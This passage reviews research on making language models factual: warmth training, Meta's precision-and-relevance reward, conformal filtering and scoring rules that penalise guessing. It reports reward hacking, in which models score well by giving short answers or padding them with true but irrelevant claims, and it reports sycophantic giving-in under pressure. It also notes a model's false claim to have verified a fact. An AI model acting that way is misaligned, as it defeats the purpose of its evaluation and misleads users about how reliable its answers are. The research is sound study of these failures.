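Across these nine results, neutral training lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points and warm training by 5.9. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost about a point more than the neutral ones, while the neutral version of DeepSeek lost nearly four points more than the warm one. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests. The mechanism from FLAME's pilot study could also have contributed, since the replies came from a different model and may have contained facts that these smaller models did not know. Nobody has tested this.

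For small models and plain questions, then, the general effect of fine-tuning can account for the whole loss of accuracy. Warmth could still be a cause in the other cases. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold had at least 32 billion parameters, and their own results suggest that fine-tuning damages small models more easily. The neutral control also provides little evidence about users with false beliefs, where the warm models did worst. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions of opinion, on which the models already sided with the user about 95% of the time before fine-tuning, so it could hardly increase.

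Evidence also comes from prompts, which can change a model's tone without any training. When Shi and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B to be a warm and supportive friend, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 58%. GPT-4o-mini lost only one point on that test but 11 on TriviaQA, where strict matching may have penalised chattier wording. Ibrahim and colleagues also found losses from prompting, though smaller and less consistent than those from training.

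Both causes are probably real. Fine-tuning on unsuitable data lowers accuracy whatever the tone, and asking for warmth in every response can lower it further, especially when a correct answer means contradicting the user. A neutral control for the larger models, including prompts that state false beliefs, would show how much each cause contributes.

### Matching the tone to the question

Neither cause makes warmth and accuracy incompatible. Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate. Compared with a plain prompt that discouraged emotional language, it raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 74% to 80% and its empathy score on counselling questions from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini improved on both measures too. The prompt for unconditional warmth raised Llama's empathy score to 4.7, but no prompt combined that much warmth with the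 best accuracy.

A similar distinction can be built into training. Shi and colleagues made two versions of a smaller dataset, with 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Even training on the uniformly warm version now lowered scores by less than a point on average across the three tests in the table. This may be partly because it made the models less warm than the earlier training had, judging by the counselling questions.

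The choice of tone mattered more for honesty. The versions with a varied tone scored 42%, 51% and 62% on the MASK honesty test, while the uniformly warm ones scored 27%, 22% and 55%. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the replies. As with FLAME, treating every prompt alike lowered scores, and sorting the prompts reduced the loss.

So far, training for empathy with reinforcement learning has brought back the trade-off with accuracy. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Shi and colleagues raised the empathy score from 3.6 to 3.9, but scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about six points. The reward included an accuracy rating, but the judge had no reference answer to check against.

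Current models have not solved the problem either. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing a point over five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings, because many earlier tests had counted sympathy as giving in. Their example is a user who believes the Earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for it. A good reply would tell him that the Earth is round and be kind about the humiliation, neither of which requires knowledge the model lacks. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and when told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive.

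## Meta's experiment: rewarding a model for true claims

Rewarding a model for pleasing people can make it less accurate, and one alternative is to reward it for accuracy. Chen and colleagues at Meta tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They first posted the work in August 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They changed only the reward between training runs, so the results show fairly directly what each reward does. Rewarding precision alone made the answers far more accurate but less helpful. Adding a small reward for helpfulness reversed that loss while keeping almost all of the gain in accuracy.

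### Short answers and irrelevant ones

An answer with one true claim has the same precision, 100%, as an answer with fifty true claims, but it is much easier to write. A model scored only on precision can therefore do well by writing less. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five published training methods. The method with the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, produced biographies that averaged three words. They were this short because the model had been fine-tuned on short quiz answers, not because it had been rewarded for precision.

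One remedy is to reward the number of true claims as well. That leaves another loophole, because the checker does not test whether a claim answers the question. In one of Meta's early experiments, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he was an immigration attorney, adding that "specific details about his work are not readily available", and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could score very well on both measures by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

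Both faults are forms of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

### The reward formula

To close both loopholes, the researchers added two terms to precision:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·J

T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore finds supported by web search results. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. The 1 added to T avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims, and the logarithm makes each further true claim add less than the one before. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

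Suppose a model could give three answers to the question about Wildes. The short one makes four claims, all true. The long one makes 50 claims about him, of which 40 are true, and is the only one the judge prefers to the original model's answer. The third makes 42 claims about immigration law, of which 40 are true. Taking the logarithm as natural, the rewards are:

| Reward | Short | Long | Off-topic |
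|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.930 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.967 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 0.800 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.816 | 0.921 | 0.967 |

When only precision is rewarded, the short answer scores slightly higher than the long one. Adding a small reward for detail puts the long answer slightly ahead. The judge's preference is worth 0.1, about as much as ten points of precision, which puts the long answer well ahead of the short one but still behind the off-topic one. The relevance term can therefore keep a model on topic only when going off topic would gain it less than about ten points.

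The precision term can encourage both faults by itself. Adding a claim raises F/(T + 1), on average, if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the fraction's current value. If an answer makes 43 claims and 30 are true, the threshold is 68%. Adding an uncertain date in Wildes's career would lower the expected score, while adding a safe remark about what immigration lawyers do would raise it. Rewarding detail lowers the threshold to 67% with λ = 0.01 and to 60% with λ = 0.1.

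### How the researchers trained the model

Another Meta model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 questions that call for facts, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 of these questions, reasoning about the information it had learned before giving each answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most precise answer to each question.

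The researchers used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. This is called online training because the model learns from answers it writes during training. It requires a fast checker, but VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds.

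During training, the judge was the original Llama-3.1-8B. It wrote its own answer to the question, then compared it with the trained model's answer and chose the better one. It was instructed not to focus on factual accuracy or let length influence its choice. For the final tests, the researchers used the standard version of VeriScore and a stronger judge, GPT-4o.

### What each part of the reward changed

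These are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is against the original model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| Online: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Online: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
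| Online: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Online: all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Online: all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and lowered the win rate to 43.5%. The number of supported claims also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0, so the answers did not become less detailed. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers had earlier cut supported claims by a quarter. Adding 1 to T may have helped prevent a further loss of detail, because an answer with a single true claim then scores only 0.5.

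Adding the reward for detail also raised precision, to 74.5%. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This would help explain the rise, since adding harder, more specific facts would be unlikely to raise precision. These answers did worst with the judge, although they had the highest precision in the table. The size of the change is surprising, because with λ = 0.01 the step from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The researchers report one result per setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

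Adding relevance to the precision reward instead raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. The researchers chose this setting for their main model. Compared with the original model, it was 23.1 points more precise, made 23% more supported claims and won slightly more than half of the comparisons. The model still had no search tool, so the original must have been well inside its frontier for accuracy and helpfulness.

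Rewarding relevance reduced factual accuracy more when the reward also included detail. Precision fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, and the model made five or six fewer supported claims. Many of the lost claims were presumably true but irrelevant ones that had inflated the score, so these figures overstate what a reader would lose. With the larger weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Beyond some point, adding true claims made the answers worse in the judge's view.

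The researchers' example of a better answer is about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model named the wrong founder, invented a figure for emergency visits and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out the founder and the visit figure and added the hospital's address. It also wrote that the hospital had been "adapting to the needs of the city", which is hard to dispute and tells the reader very little. In its reasoning, the model said it had verified the address before, but it had no search tool and could only have recalled it.

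### Equal accuracy with unequal helpfulness

The DPO model had almost the same precision as the main online model (67.8% against 68.1%), but its win rate was much lower (37.8% against 54.4%). On each of the six sets of questions, the online model's win rate was between 11.5 and 18 points higher, while precision never differed by more than four points. The two are versions of the same model with about equal accuracy, so much of the helpfulness that the DPO model lost was due to how it was trained rather than to its accuracy.

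Online training accounts for only part of the difference. To make pairs for DPO, the researchers took ten answers to each question and chose the two furthest apart in precision, provided their lengths were similar. They did not consider relevance, so DPO did not specifically train the model to stay on topic. It is fairer to compare DPO with online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. On that basis, the relevance reward accounts for about 11 of the 17 points between the two models, leaving about 6.

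Even those six points have more than one possible cause. DPO used pairs collected before training began, so the pairs did not reflect how the model changed during training. The online reward also slightly favours longer answers at equal precision, while the DPO pairs were matched for length.

Chen and colleagues did not test DPO with pairs matched for relevance. FLAME had tried something similar and reported a win rate of 51.2% against standard training. When Amatya and colleagues repeated FLAME, they reproduced the gain in accuracy, but the win rate was only 37.7%. They had to use substitute reward models and a different judge, so it is unclear whether the lower win rate came from FLAME's method or from these substitutions. Still, their result makes it less certain that offline training can keep answers both accurate and helpful.

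### Automatic checkers and model judges

All the evidence on helpfulness comes from GPT-4o's judgments, which seem to give little weight to truth. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare answers from QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, and Qwen-2.5-32B, its counterpart without that training. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time, although their precision was 13 points lower. A high win rate therefore suggests mainly that a model's answers are relevant and well presented.

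The main model was also trained for nearly the same test, since a judge compared its answers with the original model's in both training and the final evaluation. The final evaluation used a different judge, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned one judge's quirks, but both judges could still favor the same kinds of answers.

The researchers did not have people rate the answers or check the claims, citing cost. Amatya and colleagues have since partly checked VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims from their own models, and where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore probably underestimates precision. A model trained on its verdicts also loses reward for some true claims that are hard to confirm, which further encourages safe generalities.

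### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had mixed results with similar rewards. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with VeriScore as the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Luo and colleagues used Meta's full formula as a comparison for their own method, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth as much training as Meta and updated only a small set of added weights. All three teams tested biographies, where Meta's gain was large. They used different checkers, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

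| Study | Model | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (original) | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 47.1% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 48.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% |

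One team doubled Qwen3-8B's precision and the other lowered it slightly. They used different training questions and somewhat different versions of the reward, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results. Luo and colleagues' largest model gained an average of 2.2 points of precision across five tests. Their Llama-3.1-8B gained hardly any, but its recall, based on the number of supported claims, rose from 68% to 81%. The evidence that the method makes larger models more precise is therefore weak.

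Amatya and colleagues say that their run tests only a tenth of the training, not the method itself. Their most useful finding is that the reward can favor claims that are true but irrelevant. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model said that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple. The precision term was 0.93 for the first answer and 0.84 for the second. Both answers came from a run without the relevance term, but in a second run with the full formula, the reward still tended to rise with the number of irrelevant true claims.

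This shows that the Leon Wildes problem can persist despite Meta's remedy, at least in the reward, but not that the training caused such answers. Irrelevant true claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies, compared with 36% to 46% of those from the other methods that produced long biographies.

The reproduction also showed that accuracy on the short questions of TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, a loss that Meta's tests of long answers could not detect. Almost all of the drop came from the first stage of fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy to 23.6% before the model was trained with the reward.

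Chen, Asai and colleagues did reproduce the loss of helpfulness. Training Qwen3-8B on VeriScore cut the share of false claims from 61.9% to 40.6%, averaged over two tests, but also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2. They describe no separate reward for relevance, so their training resembles Meta's experiment that rewarded precision alone. They too found irrelevant facts and superficial, trivially true statements in the model's answers.

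### Giving the model sources

A better reward can train a model to choose among the claims it could make, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. Luo and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between improving the reward and supplying facts. On biographies, Qwen3-14B scored 43.5 on VeriScore, which combines precision and recall. Training with Meta's reward raised the score to 47.7, while giving the model retrieved documents without that training raised it to 87.6. On a broader set of questions, the reward raised the score from 70.7 to 73.4, and documents raised it to 81.8. Lack of knowledge seems to limit these models much more than the reward does, especially on obscure people.

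Neither Luo and colleagues nor the Meta team combined the reward with search, though the Meta team suggests doing so in future work. Adding search would probably leave the same loopholes in a different form. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a paper on training models to write long answers from retrieved sources, warns that scores for faithfulness to sources favour empty sentences and copied ones, like those of Bing Chat in 2023. Its proposed remedy includes checking each sentence against the question alone and giving no credit to those that are trivially true.

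### Rewards that are harder to exploit

Chen, Asai and colleagues had more success with a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Once an answer is free of errors, adding irrelevant facts can't raise its reward and might introduce an error. Qwen3-8B trained this way made false claims 37.5% of the time, slightly less often than with the VeriScore reward, and its AlpacaEval score hardly changed, at 53.9.

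The model came close to the ideal of dropping only false claims from its biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the average biography lost about 16 false claims.

A model can also exploit this reward by writing short answers, which have fewer chances to contradict anything. The model learned to write brief, uninformative answers when the researchers applied only a weak penalty for drifting from its original version. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Meta's result still needs confirmation, because Luo and colleagues tried the same reward on the same model and average precision rose by only 2.4 points, with no gain on biographies.

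Other designs add more checks. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, and adds a reward for readability and a penalty for excessive length. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) require relevance instead of giving a bonus for it. An answer below a set standard of relevance gets −1 however many true claims it makes, so the facts about immigration law would not raise the score. If the answer meets the standard, each true claim adds 0.4 and each false one subtracts 0.6.

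A claim with probability p of being true then adds p − 0.6 on average, so it is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely. In the biography with twenty claims, this rule keeps the 16 claims that are at least 70% likely to be true and drops the four at 40%. The threshold stays at 60%, whereas the one in Meta's formula rises as the rest of the answer becomes more accurate.

Liu and Wang report 65.9% accuracy on biographies, compared with 47.1% for Meta's method. The 47.1% probably comes from Chen and colleagues' paper, which reports the same figure, and not from a new run. Liu and Wang's untrained model scored 45.7% on their test, and the Meta team's scored 25.9% on its own test, so the two methods gained about the same, 20 and 21 points. Liu and Wang also trained their model to estimate its confidence in each claim, so the reward alone cannot explain their gain. Their 60% threshold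 is fixed during training, whereas other methods let the user decide how accurate an answer needs to be.

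## Factuality on demand: letting the user set the required accuracy

The rewards described so far fix the balance between accuracy and detail during training, so every user gets the same one. But a doctor checking a dose may want only what is certain, while a novelist looking for period detail may accept some errors in return for more material. Gong and colleagues proposed factuality-controlled generation, in which users state the accuracy they need along with their question, and trained a small model to respond to such requests. Their model became more accurate when asked to, but most of its answers still missed the target. An older method, conformal factuality, usually meets its targets, but often by deleting most of the answer.

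### Making an answer for each target

Gong and colleagues could find no existing set of answers written to different levels of accuracy, so they made one:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, drafts a biography without any accuracy target.
2. GPT-4 splits the draft into single claims.
3. Mistral-7B gives its confidence in each claim.
4. The researchers delete the least confident claims, one at a time, until Wikipedia supports the required share of those left.
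5. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the draft's wording where possible.

They did this for 450 people, with targets from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the results. The trained model is meant to select its claims as it writes, so nobody has to delete any afterwards.

The researchers delete the claims the model is least sure of first and use Wikipedia to decide when to stop. If the claim the model is surest of is false, deleting in this order can't produce a fully accurate version, so they leave that example out. The 450 people and ten targets could have given 4,500 training examples, but the final set has 3,302. The missing examples presumably pair strict targets with people the model knows little about. The model therefore had little practice with the hardest cases and never saw one where the right response was to write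 nothing.

### Most biographies missed the target

The researchers tested the model on 183 other people. The table gives the share of biographies that met each target.

| Target | No target given | Target in the prompt, no training | Target in the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Stating the required accuracy in the prompt did not help the untrained model. Gong and colleagues write that "frontier models" fail at this, but they tested only Mistral-7B, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

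After training, average accuracy rose with the requested level. The improvement at 80% amounts to about five biographies and could easily be due to chance. The improvement at 100% is much more convincing, because the number of fully supported biographies rose from zero to about 43.

The setting still doesn't work as a user would expect. A fully supported biography also meets the 80% target, so someone who needed at least 80% accuracy would have got it more often by asking for 100% (at least 23.6% of the time) than by asking for 80% (18.7%). This is probably because the model writes less at the strictest setting, and a short biography has fewer chances to contain an error. Even at that setting, more than three quarters of the biographies included at least one claim that Wikipedia did not support, and the user couldn't tell which ones.

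### Whether the user loses information

Gong and colleagues report that the improvement did not reduce informativeness, meaning that at equal accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained more information than those of the model that was only prompted. They describe this difference as "not large", with the clearest advantage at high accuracy, and show it as curves without giving figures. Users still give up some information when they raise the accuracy target, because the training examples teach the model to leave out more as the target rises.

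In their introduction, they define informativeness as the number of supported claims relative to the answer's length, but in their methods they define it as the total number of claims, correct or not. The biography with twenty claims shows how much the difference matters, if length is proportional to the number of claims.

| Measure of information | Keep all twenty | Keep the best ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
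| All claims | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| Supported claims | 15.3 | 9.5 | −38% |
| Supported claims relative to length | 0.77 | 0.95 | +24% |

Counting all claims exaggerates the loss of information, because deleted falsehoods count as lost too. Dividing supported claims by length hides the loss, because the result is almost the same as factual precision and so tends to rise with accuracy.

The comparison between the two models is safer. If two biographies are equally accurate, the one with more claims also has more supported claims, so the choice between the first two measures hardly matters. Gong and colleagues describe their curves by number of facts, which suggests that they used the total. If so, the trained model probably makes slightly better use of its knowledge. But the evidence doesn't show how many true claims a user loses by raising the required accuracy from 80% to 100%, or whether the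 remaining claims are relevant, a quality that Meta had to reward separately in its experiment.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) gives figures for this kind of loss in a larger model. Here the developer chooses the level of caution and trains a separate model for each level. The training examples are the model's own drafts with the errors removed, and starting from less accurate drafts produces a more cautious model. In mathematics, medicine and code, where one step may depend on the last, the researchers replaced everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

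At the most cautious setting, 87% of what Llama3-70B wrote was correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained an average of only 25% of the correct content that a full answer needs, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. When the model used a less cautious setting, GPT-5 preferred its biographies to the original model's 66% of the time, but preferred its answers in the other three subjects only 42% to 45% of the time. A biography is still useful without an uncertain date, but a program with half its code missing may not be.

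In another version, the model kept doubtful steps but marked them as uncertain. This preserved about as much content as ordinary fine-tuning, and the unmarked steps were about as reliable as the steps that remained when the model deleted doubtful ones. Deleting doubtful steps instead of marking them therefore caused some of the content loss.

### A guarantee for the whole answer

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that deletes claims from an answer after the model has written it. The method works with any model and requires no training, but people must first check the claims in a set of sample answers. For each sample, the researchers record s, the highest confidence score among its false claims. Deleting every claim that scores s or lower would leave that sample free of errors.

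With n samples and a target of 1 − α, they sort the values of s from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the cut-off:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The system then deletes from a new answer every claim that scores at or below the cut-off. Suppose there are 49 samples and the target is 80%, so k is 40. If the new question is of the same kind as the samples, its s is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. If s takes one of the lowest 40 places, it is below the cut-off, and the system removes every false claim. The probability of an answer free of errors is therefore 40/50, or 80%.

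This target is much stricter than Gong and colleagues' 80%, which is the share of claims that are supported. In the biography with twenty claims, a model could keep 18, including two that are only 40% likely to be true, and its expected accuracy would still be just over 80%. Gong and colleagues' prompt tells the model to output information it is 80% confident in, which suggests a third meaning, that each claim must be at least 80% likely to be true. Only ten claims meet that standard. For an 80% chance that the whole answer is true, the model could keep only four claims, each 95% likely, if errors are independent (0.95⁴ is about 81%). A user offered a setting marked "80%" would need to know which meaning applies.

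The guarantee holds on average over questions like the samples, but not for each topic separately. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight topics combined, with a target of 80%. It left 85.6% of the answers about inventions free of errors, but only 73.3% of those about landmarks. The paper's own version, which adjusts the cut-off to each prompt, brought every topic to between 79% and 82% while deleting about as much overall. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantee can fail when questions differ from the samples or when misleading material is present. The guarantee also covers only what the checkers counted as true, and an empty answer always passes.

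### How much text the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with biographies, Google search questions and mathematics problems, checking the answers to 50 of each by hand. To measure confidence in a claim, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many repeated it. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from 25–30% to about 80%, while about half of the claims remained. For Google search questions, the share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 percentage points after removing a quarter of the claims. Mathematics improved by a similar amount after removing a tenth. Most biographies were still informative, but one, of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, was reduced to saying that the model was uncertain and suggesting a search engine.

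Filtering removed many more claims from the output of Mistral-7B, the model that Gong and colleagues trained. When Rubashevskii and colleagues applied the original method to its biographies, 81.4% were free of errors, but the filter had deleted 82.5% of the claims, which would leave three or four out of twenty. The two studies of Mistral-7B covered different people and used different checkers, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model this weak cannot produce full biographies with a reliable guarantee of accuracy.

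A poor measure of confidence adds to the loss, because the filter then deletes more true claims than necessary. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, filtering with the usual score kept 24% of the claims, while filtering with a score that combined four measures of confidence kept 39%. The model and the target were the same, so the usual score caused the extra deletions.

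Newer models with search still have the problem. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times per question before they applied the filter. These are the results for 60 Google search questions.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, of the answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
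| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

At the 95% target, the filter removed everything from five out of six answers, and only 89% of the rest were fully supported. The method still met its target because empty answers counted as correct. A user who received a non-empty answer therefore had less assurance of its accuracy than the setting implied.

Other combinations of model and question set did better, but even the best left any claims in only 60% of answers at this target. Part of the loss probably comes from scoring claims by how closely they resembled the retrieved passages, since a false claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it. The researchers also set each cut-off from only 30 answers, so at 95% the highest-scoring false claim in those answers determined how much the filter deleted from every new answer.

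### Choosing the amount of detail instead

Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing the share of claims to keep, instead of the required accuracy. Their system aims to keep a set share, such as 70%, and reports how likely the remaining text is to be free of errors. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee allowed the system to keep almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of errors, as judged against reference answers. For biographies, the confidence scores were less reliable, and the researchers had to allow up to three false claims to keep most of the text with a meaningful guarantee. This method doesn't make the answers more accurate, but it lets users see how likely errors are before they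 rely on an answer.

A system can also make a doubtful claim less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's Bard chatbot, which in 2023 wrongly stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Deleting the claim would also have removed the true part, that the telescope had photographed such planets. In the paper's method, the model writes increasingly general versions of each doubtful claim, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. The paper also describes a way to choose the threshold so that the share of false claims is likely to stay below a limit the user sets.

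They tested five models and measured information by how far each claim narrows down the people or things it could describe. Making claims more general gave a better balance between accuracy and information than deleting them, by up to 36% on their overall measure. The models' knowledge was the same in both cases, so deletion discarded information the models could have kept. The gain matters less to a reader who needs the missing detail, since someone asking for an exact date of birth may have little use for the year.

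## Saying "I don't know": scoring rules that reward guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so, which researchers call abstention, as distinct from refusal on safety grounds. Models often guess instead, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames the way developers score them. Most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that Nature published in May 2026, added tests of newer models. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their theory also explains why false answers arise before anyone has scored the model.

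### Facts the model has never seen

Suppose a model's training text contains many people's birthdays and no false statements. Einstein's birthday appears many times, so the model learns it. Other people's birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so the model can't work out one it has never seen.

Pretraining teaches the model to complete "was born on" as ordinary text does, usually with a date and seldom with an admission of ignorance. When asked about someone who wasn't in its training data, the model therefore tends to give a date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

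The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only one about that person. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about one in five further statements would be about someone whose birthday is not in the text. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors need not be about the 200 people mentioned once, since a large model could memorise their birthdays.

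The exact lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance, and δ measures how far the model's output departs from the proportions in its training text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for large datasets.

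The proof assumes that every training example is either true or an admission of ignorance, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. It also assumes that each fact is random, independent of the others and written in only one way. Real text doesn't meet these assumptions. Falsehoods in the data would probably raise the error rate, while connections between facts would let a model guess better than chance.

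Missing facts don't explain every error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3". The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

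### Why the errors are avoidable

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound allows for this through δ. This term concerns the answers to which a model gives a probability above 1/E. It is the difference between their combined share of the model's output and their combined share of the training text. If a model always abstains, "I don't know" makes up all of its output but only a small part of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops below zero.

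Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by correcting the mismatch. Later training doesn't have to keep it small. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the first paper, Vempala (2025) said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

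That program would be of little use to most people, though. If a birthday is missing from the model's data and the model can't search for it, no change to the training method will let the user get it. The model can still avoid stating a false date, provided it can detect which dates it has learned.

### The penalty that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Their proposed rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is how sure the user wants the model to be. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

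p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t, so answering improves the model's average score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Liu and Wang's reward for single claims is the same rule with t at 0.6, scaled down.

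When t is zero, wrong answers carry no penalty, so any guess scores higher on average than abstaining. Guessing a birthday at random, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

### Two models that change places

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns of the table show points per 100 questions under different penalties.

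| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always declining | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

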